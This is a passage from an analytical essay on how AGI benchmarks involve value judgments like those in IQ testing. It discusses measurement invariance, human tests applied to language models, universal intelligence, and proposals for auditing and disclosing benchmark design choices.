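1. People who build intelligence tests have to make value judgments that data cannot settle.
2. People who build AGI benchmarks have to make the same kinds of judgment.
3. In IQ testing, those judgments favoured people who already ranked high in society, and institutions used the scores to keep others low.
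4. The judgments behind AGI benchmarks, and the uses of their scores, have the same effect.

Premises 1 and 2 support the weak conclusion that AGI benchmarks involve value judgments that their makers should state. The strong conclusion, that AGI benchmarks reproduce social hierarchy, needs all four premises. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue for the weak conclusion. They raise the strong one mainly by asking which measures of machine intelligence might reinforce harm to marginalised communities.

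### Where benchmark makers use judgment

The 1937 Stanford-Binet is enough to establish premise 1. Terman and Merrill balanced scores between the sexes but not between social classes, and no trial of the items could have determined that choice.

In support of premise 2, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find three points where makers of IQ tests and makers of machine learning benchmarks use the same kind of judgment: the choice of tasks, the standard of validity, and path dependence, in which a benchmark leads researchers towards the kinds of model that already do well on it.

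SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language models, averages the scores on eight language tasks into one measure of "general-purpose language understanding", but critics have argued that its makers chose the tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, started from uses of language models that matter to people, and included a test of whether a model can recognise abusive text. No theory of language dictates either choice of tasks. HELM's makers acknowledged this and called their tasks and measures "complex and contested social constructs".

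Developers often train a model on part of a collection of examples and test it on the rest. A high score is then valid evidence that the model has learned the collection, but not that it will work elsewhere. To test for that, a developer has to decide where else the model should work. For example, a model that recognises abuse in American English may miss it in Nigerian English, and whether this counts as a failure depends on whom the developer wants to serve.

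Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for similar choices in definitions of AGI. Besides economic value and physical skill, they find disagreements about the following:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Only its results matter | It must also think in a human-like way |
| Breadth | It must be good at nearly everything | It can match people without being general |
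| What to compare | One system with one person | A system with a firm, or with all of humanity |
| Setting | Working alone on a set task | Dealing with other people and systems |
| Goals | Achieving whatever goals it receives | Also judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurement | Include only what researchers can measure | Include things that they can't yet measure |

Whether a machine has to think like a person to get the same results is a factual question, so not every row is purely a matter of values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a definition shouldn't settle that question in advance.

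The clearest value judgment is whether intelligence includes judging goals or only achieving them. Under most definitions, a system that turned the whole world into paperclips because someone had asked for paperclips would be highly intelligent. If intelligence includes judging goals, a system might show more of it by objecting. IQ tests have always fit the usual definitions, because the examiner sets the goal and the score reflects how well people achieve it. The Kpelle farmers who thought sorting by category was foolish would have lost marks for disagreeing about the goal.

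One reply is that a definition is only a convention, like the length of a metre. *Levels of AGI* describes its scale partly this way, as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that one scale may not suit all these purposes. A scale of risk might weight breaking into computers heavily and bookkeeping very little, while a scale of usefulness might do the reverse. Anyone who wants a single scale has to decide which purpose matters most.

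Another reply is that the weak conclusion is trivial, since anyone who measures something has to choose what to measure. This is largely true, but the choice needs more defence for a test of general intelligence than for a chess rating, which is meant to measure only chess. Calling something a test of general intelligence implies that it covers the abilities that matter, so its makers have to justify what they leave out.

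It is less clear how much stating the judgments helps. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that researchers document them and that conferences ask ethics reviewers to look for them. A year later, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite Ahmad Elabbar's work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Elabbar argues that openness about value judgments does little for readers who lack the expertise to work out the alternatives.

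How far the critique of IQ tests applies to AGI benchmarks depends on which design choice is being criticized. Readers can easily reweight the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5. But if a benchmark leaves out an ability, readers have to write a new test and run the models on it to find out how the omission affected the results.

### How a language model differs from a schoolchild

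Premise 3 is true of much of the history, though some critics exaggerate it. It fits *Buck v. Bell* well but the 1924 Immigration Act badly. Premise 4 is much harder to defend, because language models differ in at least three ways from the people IQ tests harmed.

Language models are not a disadvantaged group. The low scores Terman reported for Mexican and Black children added to disadvantages those children already had in law, housing and work. A language model has no history of exclusion, and the English-language slant of many questions probably raises its score.

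A low score also doesn't limit a model's training the way it limited some children's education. California put low-scoring children in classes where schools expected less of them, whereas AI developers usually respond to a low score with more training, as they apparently did with the ARC puzzles. A type of model that does badly may lose funding, but the researchers who work on it bear that loss.

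Finally, nobody infers a model's heredity from its score. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li concede in a footnote that research on human intelligence is concerned with hereditary and environmental causes in a way that benchmarking is not. This difference deserves more than a footnote, because the belief that intelligence is inherited led testers to treat a child's result on one day as a permanent rank, as Terman did with two Portuguese brothers. A model's developer knows that the score came from a design, a body of data and a training process, and can change all three. Some sceptics do claim that a particular design can never learn to reason or plan. That is a claim about inborn limits, but it has no implications for anyone's children, and developers can test it by building the next version.

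### What happens to people

Critics can accept all these differences and reply that their concern was always for people, not the models. People have to live with the machines companies build and with the decisions governments and employers make when someone announces that a machine has reached human level.

Speakers of less widely used languages are a good example. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard language models found the same questions in English and in other languages, after allowing for the models' overall ability. On average, 48% of a set of school mathematics problems were significantly easier or harder, relative to the rest of the test, than in English. The same was true of 32% of MMLU questions on average, and of 69% in Swahili. An English score is therefore a poor guide to which questions a model will get right in Swahili, and a Kenyan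 clinic that chooses a model by its English results could end up with the wrong one. The shifts go in both directions, so they don't show that models are worse in Swahili.

This resembles Wechsler's use of an all-white sample to set standards for every American child. In both cases, people have to rely on a measurement that left them out. But nobody concludes from a model's mistakes in Swahili that Swahili speakers are less intelligent. The clinic's patients are neglected rather than ranked, which can still do them serious harm.

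The power to define AGI can also affect people who don't have it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that whoever sets the definition decides when a company can say that AGI has arrived, and that such an announcement can move valuations, trigger or delay regulation and change what governments spend on research. It proposes asking who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A government that adopts a foreign company's definition may have no control over any of these matters. The danger is similar to that of letting a firm write its own safety standard. This is a good reason to distrust the definition, but it concerns companies' power over the public, which they can have without any theory about which people are superior.

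People may also trust a machine too much because it passed a human exam. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) connects the publicity about GPT-4's bar exam result with a case in Wyoming, where a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court decisions that an AI system had invented. Misplaced trust clearly did harm there, but the paper gives no evidence that the lawyers trusted the system because of its exam result.

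These cases support a conclusion between the weak and strong ones, that AGI benchmarks can affect how the benefits and harms of AI are distributed. To establish the strong conclusion, a critic would have to show that the choices made in designing a benchmark favour some group of people, and that someone uses its scores to put or keep other people beneath that group. The evidence so far doesn't show this for any of the main AGI benchmarks.

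The closest case that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe is software that sorts photographs of people by gender. If a benchmark's official answers assume that women have long hair, the models that reflect this assumption will score best. If companies then use those models on real people, some may change how they look to be classified correctly, and the benchmark will have strengthened the stereotype it was based on. This is a plausible way for a benchmark to help keep people in their places, but it applies to software that classifies people, whereas AGI benchmarks classify machines.

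### Measurement invariance

A separate objection to giving human tests to machines comes from psychometrics itself. Psychologists are supposed to check for measurement invariance before they compare two groups on a test. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. For a test with separate possible scores, it amounts to this:

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

X is the score, θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, and g is the person's group. The left side is the probability that someone with ability θ in group g scores x. The right side is the probability that anyone with ability θ scores x. The two must be equal for every score, ability and group. If a child in Lagos and a child in Lima are equally good at arithmetic, they must have the same chance of getting 15 out of 20, though the average scores in the two cities may still differ.

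Researchers usually test this with a simpler model of each item:

score = α + λθ + error

Here θ is 0 for a person of average ability, so α is that person's expected score. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If α is higher in one group, its members get extra marks for the same ability. If λ is close to zero in one group, the item provides very little information about ability in that group, even if it works well in the other.

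### Digit span

In a digit span test, the examiner reads out a series of digits and the person repeats them. Most adults can repeat about seven. The person cannot go back to the digits after hearing them and has to hold them in mind, so psychologists use the result as one measure of working memory.

When a researcher types the digits into a language model, the digits stay in its input while it writes the answer, so the model can copy them, as a person could if the examiner had written them on a card.

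Suppose people can repeat seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of one. The formula for people is then score = 7 + θ, where θ is how many standard deviations someone's working memory is above the average. If a model correctly repeats 1,000 digits, the formula puts its working memory 993 standard deviations above the human average, which is absurd. But a test that stops at nine digits would hide this, because the model would score nine and get a θ of 2. That is about the 98th percentile, which looks like an ordinary result for a very able person.

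In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models much of the adult Wechsler test, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. On the working memory tests, which include digit span, most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for people in their late twenties. The researchers noted that turning spoken questions into text sometimes helped the models, because the whole question stayed available as they answered. On tests of reasoning about pictures, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1th and the 10th percentile.

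If the models simply had superb working memories, they should have done well on other tasks that require working memory, as people with long digit spans tend to do. GPT-4 Turbo was among the models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues rated "very superior", but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only two points out of ten for working memory. These were not exactly the same model, and the second test also covered sounds and images, some of which GPT-4 couldn't process. Still, the results for "working memory" were very far apart for such closely related systems.

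A search game used in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* separates two parts of working memory. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that are already empty or used up. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember what they had opened, and 0.98 when they could see a list of their earlier moves, so memory had limited their scores. The models always had the list, but several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words, although the description contained no new information.

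The people had trouble keeping the information, while the models had trouble using it. Eleven people is a very small sample, the models are now old, and some of their errors came from misreading the pictures. But the results suggest how a person and a machine could get the same score on the game for different reasons.

### A test can be fair to people and still fail for machines

Digit span is a poor test of a language model's memory because the model can copy the digits from its input. This problem has nothing to do with class, race or culture. It would remain even if everyone knew the digits equally well and the test measured memory identically in every human population.

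Camilli argues against the charge of bias with the example of a stopwatch, which can be fair to every group of runners. A stopwatch will also time a car accurately, but a fast mile is good evidence of a healthy heart and lungs only if a person ran it.

The remedies therefore differ too. A publisher who suspects social bias can try out the items on more kinds of people or recruit a more representative reference group. But even if Wechsler's publisher had included children of every background, digit span would still not measure a language model's memory any better. Conversely, a spelling test might measure knowledge of English spelling equally well in people and machines, and so pass the test of invariance, but a critic could still ask why English spelling should count towards general intelligence.

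Someone who thinks Gould was wrong about nearly everything can still accept this objection, because it applies to machines the same standard that defenders of IQ tests use to argue that the tests are fair to people.

### Whether human tests work the same way in language models

Most direct tests of invariance in language models have used personality questionnaires. These usually measure five traits, including extraversion and open-mindedness, by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. Some statements are reversed, so an extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted".

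Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had answered a personality questionnaire online. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. To measure this, the researchers flipped the answers to the reversed statements and compared their average with that of the other statements. The two averages should be about equal. The gap was close to zero for people overall, 0.6 points on the five-point scale for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A gap the size of GPT-4's was unusual among people, but 11% had one at least as large.

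This habit can make a model look normal. If a model chooses "agree strongly" every time, it scores 5 on each ordinary statement and 1 on each reversed one. If each trait has equal numbers of both, the model averages 3 on every trait, close to the average person's score. A researcher who looked only at these averages might conclude that the model had a well-balanced personality.

Sühr and colleagues also asked the models to answer another questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to it form five clusters, one for each trait, but the models' answers did not.

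In their later paper, Sühr and colleagues discuss the questionnaire item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" in detail. In people, its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60, so the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

The researchers acknowledge that it is debatable whether 100 runs of one model are comparable to a sample of people. The runs may be more like one person taking the test 100 times. On 18 of the 60 statements, GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run, so those had no variation to analyse.

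Later results are mixed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that major models refuse to answer about 30% of the time on standard human questionnaires, and that scores change by 5% to 20% when researchers translate an item. But *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found human-like clusters in several newer models that were given information about particular people and imitated them. Gemma 4 did well under a range of conditions, while Qwen 3.5 Plus sometimes failed. Matching the human clusters is only the weakest form of invariance, and a model that imitates people well should reproduce the patterns in their answers whether or not it has a personality.

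Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so they are also a poor guide to ability tests. A model that agrees with everything can get a normal personality score, but it can't pass an arithmetic test that way.

People and models often do poorly on the same questions in ability tests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday causes and effects. The people got 71% right on average, and the models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of question as the people did. One model's results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's results across categories.

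Other studies find larger differences. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human answers were wrong, and the researchers found no single reason. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) considers whether models could stand in for pupils when publishers try out new questions. It reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

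A similar order of difficulty doesn't establish invariance, because people and machines could find the same items hard for different reasons. But the results do count against the idea that human tests are always meaningless for machines. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether, but this evidence supports only checking each test before using it on a new kind of test-taker, as psychologists are supposed to do when they take a test to a new country.

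### Whether a benchmark only has to predict performance

Many AI researchers would reply that they don't need to know what a benchmark measures as long as it helps them choose the better model. Sühr and colleagues take this view seriously and attribute it to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. The best evidence for this view comes from 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two well-known image recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. A developer who picked the top model on the old test would probably have picked a good one for the new test too.

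Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks are useful for this purpose, but point out that rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data. People and language models learn from different data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a similar one.

Even a ranking of models can mislead if one developer has trained for the test. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions out of about 14,000. Improving a model's accuracy in law by ten percentage points raises its overall score by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.2. A company's model could therefore overtake a rival by learning more law. That would make it a better model for a law firm, but it would be odd to say that its general intelligence had increased.

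A benchmark can also be useful without any theory of ability if someone checks its predictions directly. If models that do well on digit span also make fewer mistakes when they copy account numbers, a bank can use digit span to choose a model without deciding whether the models have working memories. The bank would need results from models, though, because the evidence that digit span predicts people's job performance came from test-takers who couldn't see the digits while recalling them.

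A claim about performance on the tasks themselves also doesn't require invariance. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, though it works differently. If Burnell and colleagues report that a system outperforms 80% of adults on a set of memory tasks, that can be true even if the system doesn't do the tasks the way people do.

AGI benchmarks use a few tasks to represent each ability, so that readers can draw conclusions about tasks nobody tested. A psychologist can expect a person with an excellent digit span to be fairly good at following long instructions, because the two correlate in people. To expect the same of a machine, a benchmark maker needs evidence that they correlate in machines.

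## Other ways to set a standard for machine intelligence

Tests designed for humans may not work the same way in machines, and they reflect people's choices about which abilities matter. Some researchers have tried to avoid those choices by defining intelligence without reference to humans. Others accept that somebody has to choose, and want the choices to be made openly or by more people.

### Universal intelligence

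*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

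Their formula adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and the term 2^(−K) gives each one its weight.

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of K halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

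Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next number, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. The weighting gives higher scores to agents that share this preference for simplicity.

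By Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess. A simple program that remembers which actions led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

No one can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Joel Veness later approximated it by testing agents on randomly generated programs, and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

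### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs all the programs. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that number is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters in many uses of K, but in the formula for intelligence K is an exponent, so ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

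Suppose only two environments matter, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the maze takes 5 bits to describe and the card game takes 10. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, while agent B does the reverse. A scores about 0.028 and B about 0.004. On a machine where the maze takes 10 bits and the card game 5, the same agents swap scores.

Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be large. Their example uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that by design gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever, and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever.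 If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With other machines, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural. But excluding unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and the best-known attempt, by Markus Müller, failed. If the rule is that the machine must be easy to translate into an ordinary computer's language, someone still has to choose the ordinary computer. Measures based on common programming languages might still rank capable agents in much the same order, just as different IQ batteries do with people. That would be a useful finding, but it would depend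 on languages that people designed for their own purposes.

Choosing the weights would require a judgment even if everyone agreed on a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A program that simulated a hospital ward would presumably be far longer than that, so an agent's ability to run the ward would barely affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The razor is advice about what to believe, and someone can follow it without thinking that performance in simple worlds matters most. Chollet also uses program length in his definition, but he openly gives each task a subjective value.

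### Rating the questions

Another approach is to measure what each question requires, so that a system's score doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for doing this. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

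In a well-known puzzle for children, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning with quantities.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the written scales. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings mostly matched theirs. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, counting only questions rated no higher on any other scale than on that one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

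That model answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. If a test maker added many copies of the hardest ones, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The method therefore avoids a problem with Humanity's Last Exam, where the choice of hard questions largely determined the early scores.

The ratings also help to predict results. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success on a question from its ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the program gave the first a better chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On benchmarks not used in training, the figure was 75%, compared with 69% for a language model trained on the text of the questions. But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model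 they tested, the figures were 71% and 70%. The newest models also reason at length before answering, so the advantage may be small for them too.

This is still better evidence than most AGI benchmarks offer, although it concerns success on other test questions and not at work.

Zhou and colleagues turn to people again to decide how far apart the levels should be. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. The researchers estimated from education statistics and the way people specialise that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question correctly, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They applied the same rule of thumb to all the scales.

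Nearly half of the world's adults have finished secondary school, so one in 100 is a surprisingly low figure for high-school questions. It could be right if most people never studied the topic or have forgotten it, but someone would have to test them to find out. Education statistics are even less help for attention or understanding other minds. One of the knowledge scales covers what most people "in a given society" pick up from daily life, but doesn't specify the society. GPT-4o gives a question about cricket a single level, even though the question may be easy in Karachi and very hard in Chicago.

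*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that the levels are not properly calibrated to any population. It proposes estimating p, the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly under exam conditions, and setting the question's level at −log(p). With base-10 logarithms, a question that 1% of people could answer would be at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer at level 3.

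This would include the adults without secondary schooling whom Burnell and colleagues leave out, but most of them would never take the test. The method starts with questions that some people have answered and uses a language model to adjust their results to the world's population. *Which Humans?* found that an earlier model's answers resembled those of Americans more than those of people in culturally distant countries. If newer models share this tendency, their estimates may be least accurate for the people the method is meant to include.

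### Profiles and chosen uses

Burnell and colleagues propose ten separate percentiles, which would avoid the need for a single overall score. GPT-5's ten scores can be combined into anything from 0% to 67.5%, depending on the method. But each percentile still combines several tasks, and Burnell and colleagues note that there are many ways to do this, from a simple total to a statistical model that accounts for difficulty. Researchers therefore still have to choose weights within each faculty.

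People who design profiles have to choose how to divide the mind into faculties. Zhou and colleagues split metacognition into three scales, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as one faculty. A system that was bad at judging its own knowledge could therefore show several weaknesses in the first profile but only one in the second. Readers may also turn a profile into a pass mark, for instance by asking whether a system is above the median on every faculty. The weakest faculty then decides the result, even more strictly than in coherence-based scores.

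HELM starts from real uses of language models and shows what it leaves out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) first sets out possible tests by task, subject and language, and lists what someone might want to measure. It then shows which of these the benchmark covers. HELM had 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The scenarios were in English, and readers could see at once that other languages were missing. By contrast, researchers had to label thousands of MMLU questions four years after its release to find out how Western it was.

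A plan like HELM's can show only the kinds of gaps its authors thought of. One that classifies tests by task, subject and language won't show that nobody tested how a model talks to children.

OpenAI's LifeVal, released in November 2026, tests AI on everyday errands. 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists finding childcare, using government services and managing personal finances among the tasks. OpenAI said that AGI should help people with the daily tasks that matter most to them. LifeVal partly addresses Waring's complaint about unpaid work, but it tests whether a system can find childcare rather than provide it.

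### Giving up AGI as a goal

Some critics would rather drop AGI as the main goal of AI research than find a better measure of it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term makes researchers seem to agree on a goal when they don't, encourages claims too vague to test, and lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for. They cite universal intelligence as an example of a definition that hides the values behind it. Legg and Hutter did describe it as free of subjective criteria, though they admitted that the choice of reference machine could affect the ranking.

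The paper recommends specific goals. For instance, a hospital could aim to reduce the time nurses spend on discharge letters and check whether it had succeeded. The paper also recommends that researchers pursue many goals by different methods, with computing power spread more evenly among them. It says that users, people in other fields, data annotators and people affected by the technology should help choose the goals.

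Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead. *Levels of AGI*, for example, separates several disagreements that other definitions treat as one, and its levels could work like the standards for self-driving cars, with specific risks at each stage. They admit they can't rule out a definition that solves the problems. But they think pursuing a single goal conflicts with pursuing many, and that the term "AGI" now attracts so much hype that careful definitions won't help.

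The point about hype is persuasive, since Huang and Brockman announced AGI without using any of the careful definitions. But companies can keep using the term after researchers drop it. The paper also suggests that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI. It proposes that democratic deliberation settle what counts as a benefit, but someone still has to decide whom to invite and what to do when they disagree, as a hospital's nurses, patients and finance director might about what kind of assistant they want.

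### Auditing a definition

J. E. Aguilera Briones, the author of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, accepts that there will be several definitions and proposes a way to judge whether each is fit for public use. An assessor rates a definition low, partial or high on five questions:

- Does it lead to a test that competent people would score the same way?
- Does it require breadth, across areas fixed in advance?
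- Does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify the people or standard for comparison?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit covers who controls the definition, including who wrote it and who may revise it. There is no total score, because in a total, a test's precision could offset a company's control over the result.

Aguilera Briones tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim succeeded only under definitions based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under definitions based on CHC, levels of capability or efficient learning, and the result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence about jobs. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't cover GPT-6 Astra. Aguilera Briones scored everything alone, and acknowledges that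 other people need to try the method before anyone can call it reliable.

The five questions suit one purpose, settling whether a system has met a definition. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to give early warning of danger should tolerate false alarms, whereas one that triggers a contract should not. Choosing a purpose is therefore another value judgment, though the paper states it openly.

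The audit matters most to countries that use definitions written elsewhere. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) notes that Chinese developers are catching up quickly but have had no part in defining AGI. A government could write its own definition, but Aguilera Briones warns that this only replaces one interested author with another if a ministry or a favoured national company controls the result and the public can't challenge it.

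### Reasons to keep a common human yardstick

If every group chose its own goals and tests, it would be hard to tell how fast AI was improving overall. IQ testing shows the value of a common measure. Flynn discovered the rise in scores because the same people had taken old and new editions of a test, and the families in *Larry P. v. Riles* could point to a disparity because California had given everyone the same tests.

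A human standard is also easier to understand. Few people know what an ability of 4.3 in natural science means, but most have some idea of what an adult can do. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear measure, people both underestimate and exaggerate what AI can do, and policymakers struggle to write good rules. To check Huang's and Brockman's claims, AGI Society had to compare Astra with tests and frameworks that other researchers had proposed.

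Using several standards can cause confusion. 虎嗅网 counts six evaluations of Astra that reached six different conclusions, and argues that this disagreement shows that AGI has not arrived. This doesn't follow, because people with different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the system became. If they shared a definition, they could at least debate whether the evidence shows that the system meets it.

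The case is weaker for laws that take effect when AI reaches a certain level. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a system can break into a power company, and a system could do that while falling far below the human median in social cognition. A law triggered only by general human-level ability would take effect too late. Comparisons with people can still help, but the relevant comparison is with professional hackers rather than a representative sample of adults.

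### A worked disclosure

A benchmark can keep the human comparison and still tell readers what its makers decided. Suppose a group of advice charities builds the Kitchen Table Test, an invented benchmark of how well AI systems handle the paperwork and planning that adults do at home. The charities could publish the following:

| Decision | What the makers chose | What they left out or don't know |
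|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Reading official letters, household arithmetic, planning, remembering details for a week, and recognising when someone needs a human adviser | Speech and physical care, which cost too much to test |
| Items | 600 tasks by residents of Leeds, Mombasa and Recife, in English, Swahili and Portuguese. The makers tried out 900 and dropped 220 that nearly everyone got right or wrong and 80 with disputed answers | Life outside cities |
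| Reference group | 1,500 adults, 500 from each city, in line with the census for age, sex and schooling; 40% did not finish secondary school | People who can't read |
| Criterion | Whether an office accepts a person's next application without sending it back. The correlation with total scores is 0.35 | Whether scores predict this for AI systems |
| Weights | Five separate scores, and a total that counts them equally | Whether the five matter equally to clients |
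| Intended use | Helping charities choose an AI assistant | The test does not support decisions about anyone's benefits, comparisons between groups of people, or announcements of AGI |

The charities would also say that they paid for the test, that a university marks the answers, and that any changes apply only to future results.

Suppose a system completes 90% of the reading tasks, 95% of the arithmetic, 70% of the planning, 20% of the memory tasks and 55% of those on recognising when to call an adviser. Its total is 66%. If memory counted double, the total would be 58%, and without memory it would be 78%. An advice centre whose clients mostly telephone would see from the first row that the test doesn't measure how well the system handles speech.

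The total of 66% puts the system at the 62nd percentile of the whole sample, but at the 48th percentile of people who finished secondary school and the 83rd of those who did not. A company could advertise the first figure as "better than most adults", but a reader who saw all three would know that the system did not outscore most adults who finished secondary school. Publishing all three also reveals that people with less schooling scored lower, which someone could misuse as Brigham misused the Army's records. If the charities published only the first figure, that misuse would be harder, but readers could not tell how much the result depended on who was in the sample.
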